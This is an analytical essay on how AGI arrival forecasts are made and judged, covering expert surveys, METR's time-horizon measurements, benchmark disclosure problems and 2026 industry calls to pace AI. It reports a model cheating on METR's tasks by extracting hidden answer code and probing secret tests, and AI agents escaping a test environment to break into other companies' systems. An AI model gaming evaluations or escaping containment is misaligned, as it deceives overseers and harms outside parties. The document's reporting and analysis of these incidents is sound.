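Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that these forecasters wanted to slow AI down but gave AI companies "essentially free publicity". They seemed independent and had influence in Washington, so their warnings were more persuasive than advertising. He thinks they helped make the companies rich and convinced the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. In his view, this may partly explain why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pressed Anthropic so hard to allow military uses that Dario Amodei had refused.

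Officials may plausibly want a technology more after hearing that it could decide the fate of the world, but Marcus doesn't show how much of the companies' growth came from such warnings. Paying customers are a simpler explanation for much of it. Epoch AI estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion during 2025, and warnings that AI might kill people are not why most customers buy a coding tool.

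Independent forecasters also criticise company dates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that events will have clearly falsified Anthropic's forecast by the middle of 2027, though its writer works on AI safety and takes the danger seriously. The post would leave readers less impressed by Anthropic's marketing. People who sincerely think AGI may arrive within a few years would also find it hard to ask a government to prepare for it without mentioning the date.

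Marcus would answer that they shouldn't have believed it. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that the forecasts of people worried about AI have almost all been wrong. That is hard to reconcile with events moving at two thirds or more of the pace *AI 2027* predicted. Mock's complaint that these forecasters treat politics as predictable is stronger, since *AI 2027* did badly on China and public opinion. But a forecast's effect on company revenues is separate from its accuracy. If Marcus is right about the publicity, forecasters have a reason to choose their words carefully, but that shouldn't change anyone's estimate of when AGI will arrive.

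### Asking thousands of researchers

One way to address the selection problem is to survey a whole field. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeated nearly all the questions from similar surveys in 2016 and 2022, so the answers can be compared over time. AI Impacts also checked for differences in response rates and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, though people with strong opinions about AGI may still have been more likely to answer.

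*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, with the 50% date 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. When the survey asked the same about every *occupation*, the 50% date was 69 years later, in 2116.

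An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The two dates should therefore be close, and if anything the date for occupations should be earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), explains the gap by arguing that automating all labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey asked when occupations would become *automatable*, not when employers would automate them. More likely, respondents thought of short, well-defined pieces of work when they read "task", and of a surgeon or a head teacher when they read "occupation".

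Smaller changes to the question also affect the answers. Some respondents gave the year by which they expected a 50% chance, and others gave the chance by a fixed year. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts forecasts by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same, which is about as large as the whole change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Since the questions hardly changed between those surveys, the move towards earlier dates is probably real, but 2047 is not a reliable measure of what researchers believe.

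The RAND report recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. Language models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the report's first draft, which human researchers directed and checked. The researchers disclosed this and saw no systematic bias in the models' errors, but their use of these models shows how hard complete independence has become.

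### Panels and tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) instead surveys the same people repeatedly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry, so it isn't free of commercial interests. FRI compares their forecasts with those of the general public and of "superforecasters", whose predictions were accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly about geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, which gave them a lot more time to think than most interviews allow.

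*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's spring 2026 forecasts for AGI, which it defines as a commercially available system that can do the non-physical work of every mainly non-physical occupation. In each occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, but expected it by 2047 if it happened.

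These figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), not an even chance, and the chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. The calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two separate questions. The question is also about what the panel will agree on, and experts may argue for years about a system that already meets the definition.

An earlier survey had shown how easily people misread questions of this type. FRI described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked respondents what share of panellists would later choose each as the best match. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. A respondent could give that answer because they were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", or because they saw a 23% chance that everybody would. FRI's original report treated the figure as the probability of rapid progress, and so did Wladawsky-Berger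 (2025). After critics objected, FRI corrected both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts and build up a track record, gives much earlier dates. In July 2026, its forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first general AI system, from about 1,900. Both dates are for passing particular tests, which a system could do and still be unable to replace an accountant. The first question requires one system to pass several tests, including a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The second adds harder versions and requires a robot to assemble a model car.

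| Forecasters | What must happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| FRI experts, 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI beats strong professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| FRI superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
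| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes four tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | October 2032 |

Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer, and people who think AGI is near are probably more interested in questions about when it will arrive. The forecasts therefore differ in who answered as well as in how they define AGI, and nobody can tell from the table how much each contributes to the gap between them.

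### Where the panels went wrong

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields, and has since scored the 38 of its 172 questions with known answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this only a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and domain experts 8.6%. Across that result and three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

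The newer panel has made similar mistakes. Late in 2025, its median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had together solved three. This makes the jump less dramatic, but AI still reached the median forecast for the end of 2030 within months.

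In a spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete programming tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. AI's measured level was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before it closed.

People who expect AGI soon did better on a similar set of questions. The AI Digest asked 421 volunteers to predict how AI would change during 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest, reports that their median forecasts were almost exactly right on very hard mathematics (40% forecast, 40.7% actual) and on research engineering. The forecasts were too low on cybersecurity (62% forecast, 82% actual) and too high on SWE-bench Verified. The volunteers also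 predicted that three AI companies' revenue would reach only $16 billion, about half the true figure, and overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem.

This doesn't mean their early dates for AGI are right, because those in the group who expected AGI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Epoch AI suggests that some people expect quick progress on tests but think the scores are a poor guide to how well AI does real work. Forecasters who agree on next year's scores can therefore disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

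A 2012 study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala is weak evidence that expertise doesn't help in predicting human-level AI. It examined 95 dated predictions and reported that those by experts looked just like those by non-experts. People still cite this result, but in 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that the comparison rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The study's other finding, that experts' dates were spread over many decades, doesn't depend on the mistake.

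### Whether independence has bought accuracy

The evidence so far doesn't show that forecasters without a commercial stake are more accurate. Amodei expected AI to take over coding too soon, while FRI's panels underestimated progress on tests. The two records are hard to compare because executives and panels have seldom answered the same questions. If a company leader submitted numbers to FRI's next survey, that would be better evidence about commercial bias than more interviews.

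Knowing the field may matter more than having no stake in the outcome. In the 2022 tournament, experts did better than superforecasters on the four AI results, though the two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 questions. Neither group's typical member beat a simple formula that extended the existing trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably but still didn't clearly beat the formula, so someone who wants to predict next year's test scores could extend the trend instead of consulting forecasters.

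Nobody has such a formula for AGI, and a good record on short-term questions doesn't seem to show whom to trust about it. In FRI's tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks. Forecasts can be scored if they concern something people already measure and will measure again within a few years, such as test scores, revenue or task length. A median forecast of AGI in 2050 can't be checked until long after people have to decide whether to act on it.

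One forecasting question from 2022 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the outcome will favour the experts' forecast by a likelihood ratio of nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' forecast by a ratio of only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09, which is hardly any evidence about whose judgement was better.

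## METR's time horizons and other capability measurements

When an executive quotes a test result that the company had no part in producing, the executive's motives don't affect the result, so a listener can judge it by how good the test was.

Any outside check needs fixed rules and an independent tester. A good test also has a realistic margin of error and enough published data for other people to redo the analysis. Even then, an interested party can stretch the result to cover something the test didn't measure, and claims about AGI nearly always do this.

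METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, publishes a "time horizon" measurement that many forecasts rely on, including *AI 2027*. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

### How METR arrives at a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The current collection has 228 tasks, ranging from one-second questions to projects that take more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained and has an answer that a program can check.

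METR then pays skilled professionals, who average about five years of experience, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If one programmer finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours (the square root of 1 × 4) rather than the ordinary average of two and a half.

Next, an AI model attempts each task several times, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results that starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls as the tasks get longer. In a post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives a formula for this curve that amounts to:

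odds of success = (*h*/*t*)^β

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *h* is four hours and β is 1, the odds of success are 4 to 1 (80%) on a one-hour task and 1 to 4 (20%) on a 16-hour task. METR picks the values of *h* and β that make the passes and failures it observed most probable.

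A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by how long it takes a person, though people often take it to mean that the AI can work alone for two hours. AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

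### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task collection and re-estimated 14 models. Five of them show the trend:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
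| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

The intervals are wide, but the horizon rose about ninetyfold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, far more than measurement error could produce. The doubling time depends on the starting year, and METR found 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It also depends on the tasks, since the old collection gave 165 days since 2023. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the estimated growth over the same period faster.

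Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. METR now puts its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, after correcting a mistake on 3 March. Its software had been penalising steep curves, so the fitted curves were a little too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line further to the right, and this had inflated their horizons by up to 20%. (The January figures above still contain the error.)

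By then, even people close to the work had been surprised by AI's capabilities. On 14 January, a METR employee made software forecasts for the whole of 2026, which already felt "much too conservative" the following month (Planned Obsolescence, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, 2026).

METR then tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added the model to its chart in May, along with a warning that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of those tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so when a model can do most of them, there is little data for fitting the upper part of the curve. The chart had no newer model in early September 2026.

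### Extrapolating to a working month

METR has used 167 hours as the length of a working month. Going from a horizon of 12 hours to 167 takes about 3.8 doublings. The date when that would happen depends on the doubling time, and this example counts from early February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. That model's horizon at 80% reliability was only about 70 minutes, so at that standard a working month is about 7.2 doublings away.

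| Doubling time | Working month at 50% | Working month at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| Four months | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | December 2029 |

In June 2026, Anthropic gave a doubling time of four months, which is close to METR's own figure for the period since 2023. The 80% column assumes both horizons double at the same speed, which has been roughly true so far.

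An error in the starting figure matters less than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon in February had been six hours instead of 12, reaching a working month would take one more doubling, which adds about three months if the horizon doubles every 89 days. Changing the doubling time from 89 days to 196 delays the 50% date by more than a year.

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January update, predicts that the recent fast growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027. It links that growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Companies can quickly increase the share of computing they devote to reinforcement learning while that share is small, but not once it is large. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, argues that the doublings must eventually speed up if AGI is possible.

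*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an outside reanalysis, fitted four differently shaped trends to METR's results and found that they matched equally well, although their projections differed widely. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) says that changing one assumption about accelerating growth can move the AI Futures Project's forecast date for automated coding anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

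### Why a working month is not AGI

Even if the trend holds exactly, the dates in the table are for software-related work, not AGI. METR found that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models saw poorly. Closing a hundredfold gap would take 6.6 doublings, or 1.6 years at the fast rate and 3.6 years at the slow one. Physical work is further behind. The researcher who wrote METR's note, and who helped write the original time horizon paper, put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

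The people METR times also start each task without background knowledge of the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or a freelancer, not someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours. An employee's month of work usually depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with the code, and colleagues who change their minds about what they want. METR's tasks include no exchanges with another person, so it is unclear what a month-long horizon would mean. It could mean that the AI can do a month's work with a manager's usual feedback, or that it can do the whole job alone. METR concludes in its note that there is "no right answer".

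A 50% success rate is also too low for much of the work people are paid to do. Some tasks aren't worth handing over unless the AI succeeds 98% of the time, especially if checking the answer takes nearly as long as doing the work. METR can't measure a 99% horizon, because that would take about 300 varied tasks at each length. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors, since if 2% of them were broken, every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

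### How firm the numbers are

The longest tasks matter most for measuring the strongest models, but they are also the least reliable part of the collection. METR has timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Where METR could compare its estimates with people's actual times, it calculated that about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length.

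Errors of that size probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because a task with a very long estimate is more likely than average to have been overestimated. METR's rough correction for this lowers Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Also leaving out the tasks whose text is public lowers it to 5 hours 20 minutes. METR's analyst warns against relying on either number, but together they suggest that the 12-hour estimate could easily be twice the true figure.

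Very easy tasks can distort the result too. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have taken a person a few minutes. Fitting the curve to these failures flattens all of it, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. When METR's analyst changed all the results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results were now strictly better.

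Estimates of nine hours and 12 hours are both within METR's published interval, and the analyst thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. If a journalist reports that one model has beaten another by two hours, that difference is within the measurement noise.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is large, about tenfold for Claude Opus 4.6, and its true size is disputed. According to the outside reanalysis, METR's 80% figures are about ten times too high because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. Some one-hour tasks are far harder for AI than others, and anyone who assigns many of them will assign hard ones too. Accounting for this would put the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 closer to seven minutes than to 70. METR's correction for errors in task length instead raises the 80% figure by perhaps 20%. The two analyses correct for different problems,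 and the reanalysis seems closer to what an employer would want to know.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than real work. They have to be tasks that a program can mark, which are also the easiest for companies to train their models on. AI did worse on METR's messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged the whole piece of work rather than just whether it passed the automatic checks. Sarma and colleagues describe a trial with tools from early 2025 in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them 20% faster. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour at the time. Later tools do seem to save time, but the trial shows that a time horizon is a poor measure of productivity.

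### A horizon of 11 hours, or 270

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

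| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of the three figures robust. Someone who wanted to show that AI had stalled could quote the 11 hours, which is slightly less than Claude Opus 4.6 managed in February, while someone raising money could quote the 270 hours and say that AI had already passed a time horizon of one working month, which the fastest extrapolation predicts for January 2027.

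Even under the usual rule, the interval is too wide to test the trend. If the horizon had kept doubling every 89 days from February, the best model in late June would have reached about 36 hours. The interval of 5 to 40 hours is consistent with that figure, but also with no progress since February.

METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to judge one model, but because the judgement relies partly on the trend, it shouldn't count as further evidence for it.

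### Who pays METR and who gives it access

METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, and much of the rest comes from philanthropy. However, it uses a significant amount of free computing from the companies through access to their models. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, says several companies provide this access for research even when METR isn't evaluating a particular model.

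METR therefore depends on the companies, though not for its salaries, and it depends on them most when it tests a model before release. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR had accepted the same terms for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says both sides understood OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 Sol post to be about confidential information, and that the review changed none of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

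These terms matter less for the time horizons than for METR's judgements about safety. Once a model is public, METR can publish anything based on public information, and its policy is to release every estimate it considers sound. It also publishes its analysis code and data, which allowed an outsider to dispute the 80% figures.

Most of the tasks are private, so outsiders can repeat the statistical analysis but not the whole experiment. Keeping them private makes sense because models can pick up published test questions during training, as seems to have happened with MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which researchers removed one of the answer options and asked GPT-4 to supply it. GPT-4 got it right 57% of the time, which would be hard to do without having seen the exam.

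METR also has an interest in showing fast progress. It exists because people worry about powerful AI, and a steep chart makes its work look more urgent. But it has twice done what an organisation trying to exaggerate progress would not do. Its March correction lowered its most impressive numbers, and it put a warning next to Claude Mythos Preview when it could have announced a record.

### Three scores and what people weren't told

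In late 2024, OpenAI announced an impressive result for its o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems produced by Epoch AI. The public learned only that day that OpenAI had paid for the test's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues report that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known either. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers, but readers had to take the company's word that it hadn't, and an independent test is meant to make that unnecessary.

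Epoch AI's *Our funding* now lists every donation of $70,000 or more, including a March 2025 grant of exactly that amount for FrontierMath from the foundation Coefficient Giving. A funder of that kind has views about AI but no model of its own to be tested on the benchmark.

In 2025, Meta submitted an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick to the LM Arena leaderboard, where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had tuned this version for conversational style, and it differed substantially from the version Meta released. People were therefore voting on a model that nobody could download. A leaderboard can prevent this by ranking only publicly available models.

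GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores in September 2026 were easy to misread, even though everyone could see how they were produced. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The lower score used the same standard harness as every other company's model, while the higher one used features that OpenAI had designed to help the model manage the information it was working with.

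Both scores are legitimate. The foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other companies' models, while 99.9% is closer to what a customer with the right software could achieve. Anyone who saw the lower score in one article and the higher in another might think AI had improved a great deal in between.

METR's results also depend on the surrounding software, though less so. When it ran the same tasks on a different testing platform, its estimate for o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, and its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164.

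### RAND's ranking of signals

In a 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues rate the kinds of evidence people use to predict AGI. They give the highest rating to capital investment, growth in computing power, and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. They give a medium rating to the tendency of models to improve predictably with more computing and data, and the lowest to specific dates and forecasts of economic effects. The ratings describe how consistent and independent each signal is, not how well it predicts when AGI will arrive, but this qualification appears only in small print under the table.

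Computing power deserves its rating because it has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, outsiders can estimate it from chips and power stations, and models have so far improved as it increased. The low rating for specific dates also fits the record of the executives and panels who have named them.

The high rating for investment is harder to defend, and the best objections are in the RAND report itself. It notes that the companies spending the most also make the boldest forecasts, so the spending and the forecasts reinforce each other. It adds that a company may spend because it fears falling behind a competitor, and that a handful of very rich companies may have few other attractive investments. If all this is true, investment isn't an independent signal, and independence is one of the two things the rating is supposed to measure.

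The report argues that today's spending far exceeds that of earlier AI booms, comparing more than $300 billion a year with the roughly $500 million that Cyc, a project to give computers common sense, received over a decade. But investors who spend more aren't necessarily better informed. Telecoms companies spent vast sums on fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. They correctly predicted that internet traffic would grow but misjudged how soon the cable would pay off, and many went bankrupt.

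Spending on data centres may also pay off without AGI, which makes it an even weaker signal. Most of the investment goes on computing, so treating investment and computing power as two strong signals counts some of the same evidence twice.

The general shift towards earlier dates has a similar weakness. The RAND report calls the methods behind it independent, but survey respondents, forecasters on prediction websites and modellers all read about the same METR chart.

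### Tests for a timeline claim

A listener can put most claims about AGI's arrival through a few checks:

- **Who had the answers?** Find out who paid for the test and whether the developer saw the problems. With FrontierMath, the public learned this only when OpenAI announced its score.
- **Is it the model people can use?** Meta's leaderboard entry was not.
- **What was the set-up?** Compare scores only if the models used the same one. GPT-6 Astra's two scores differed by 37 percentage points on the same day.
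- **Does the number survive a reasonable recount?** GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon went from 11 hours to over 270 when METR changed how it counted cheating.
- **What happens at a different rate?** The working month moves from January 2027 to February 2028 if the doubling time is 196 days instead of 89.
- **Did anyone measure the thing in the forecast?** A month-long horizon on self-contained software tasks is still not a month of an employee's work, let alone AGI.
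- **Would the evidence look different if AGI were far off?** Heavy investment might not.

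## The 2026 calls by AI companies to slow down

Most of the forecasts described so far would bring money or support to the people who made them. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies predicted that AI would soon become far more powerful, and concluded that somebody should limit what companies like theirs do. This appears to go against their own interests, but critics doubt that it does.

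### What they predicted and asked for

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". In a single sentence, quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signatories asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that a week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

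The letter's signatories wanted the means to slow down but didn't ask anyone to do so yet. According to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, they included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later left to start a rival. OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes the letter's statement that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future", which is too vague to grade as a forecast.

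That same month Demis Hassabis published a plan for an American AI watchdog, modelled on the private, industry-funded body that polices Wall Street. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that companies would at first voluntarily submit their most advanced models for safety tests up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved effective, such models would have to pass them to be released in the United States. The watchdog could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year. He thought AGI was "probably only a few short years away" and warned that within 18 months, or by January 2028, models that anyone can download might pose grave cyber, biological and nuclear threats.

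Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. His other reason for pacing AI was the Hugging Face incident. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones, but he now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He called for outside evaluators inside every leading company, common standards and limits on the pace of AI in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Amodei said that pacing didn't mean halting training.

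He feared that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, which means by some point between March and September 2027. This forecast will be hard to grade because he said only that a takeover "could" be possible, and nobody should try it on the real internet. Evaluators might test it on a simulated network, but they would first have to agree on what result counts.

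Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

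Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected the proposal, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", while Beijing dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the companies had to take responsibility for the risks. When an interviewer asked him about executives who wanted regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down" (Stan 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

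On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a federal law. One was a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they also wanted companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Unlike Amodei, they didn't say who would enforce their proposals.

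OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) notes that Pachocki himself considers perplexity hard to compare between companies. Perplexity also misses the gains from letting a model reason at length before answering. OpenAI's published figures come from its private code, so this would be another milestone that the company assesses itself.

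### What had changed by December

The clearest result was access for outside evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. These terms are much better than those METR accepted from OpenAI in June. But Anthropic keeps its model architecture off limits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks the AI companies haven't delivered the full employee-like access they promised.

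No binding limit on the pace of AI has followed. The White House signed a voluntary accord with leading companies in September. A law may have a better chance once Democrats control Congress in January 2027, though Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out that Trump could veto it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei rejects even a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

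Meanwhile, the companies kept competing. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month Amodei asked for a speed limit.

### Four explanations

If the leaders are sincerely alarmed, their warnings should predate the commercial motive, and they should accept some losses because of them. Amodei was working on AI risks in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. But Anthropic weakened its own pledge to pause in February 2026, and it has kept releasing stronger models. A sincere company might still do this. Suppose two companies would both prefer slowing down together to racing, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Both will then race unless something binds them, and competition law can prevent them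 from agreeing to slow down. This is the obvious reply to Bessent. Still, asking for a law is weak evidence of sincerity, since a company that only wanted to look responsible could ask for the same law, particularly while the president seemed likely to veto it.

A second explanation is that established companies want rules to protect them from competitors. If so, they would probably ask for requirements that newcomers can't afford, a federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and protection from lawsuits for companies that comply. But Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law, and that complying with federal law shouldn't shield a company from liability. Amodei also wants to exempt small companies, and cites state laws that apply only above $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions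 spare them in practice. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that the large laboratories can afford many lawyers and would end up writing the rules.

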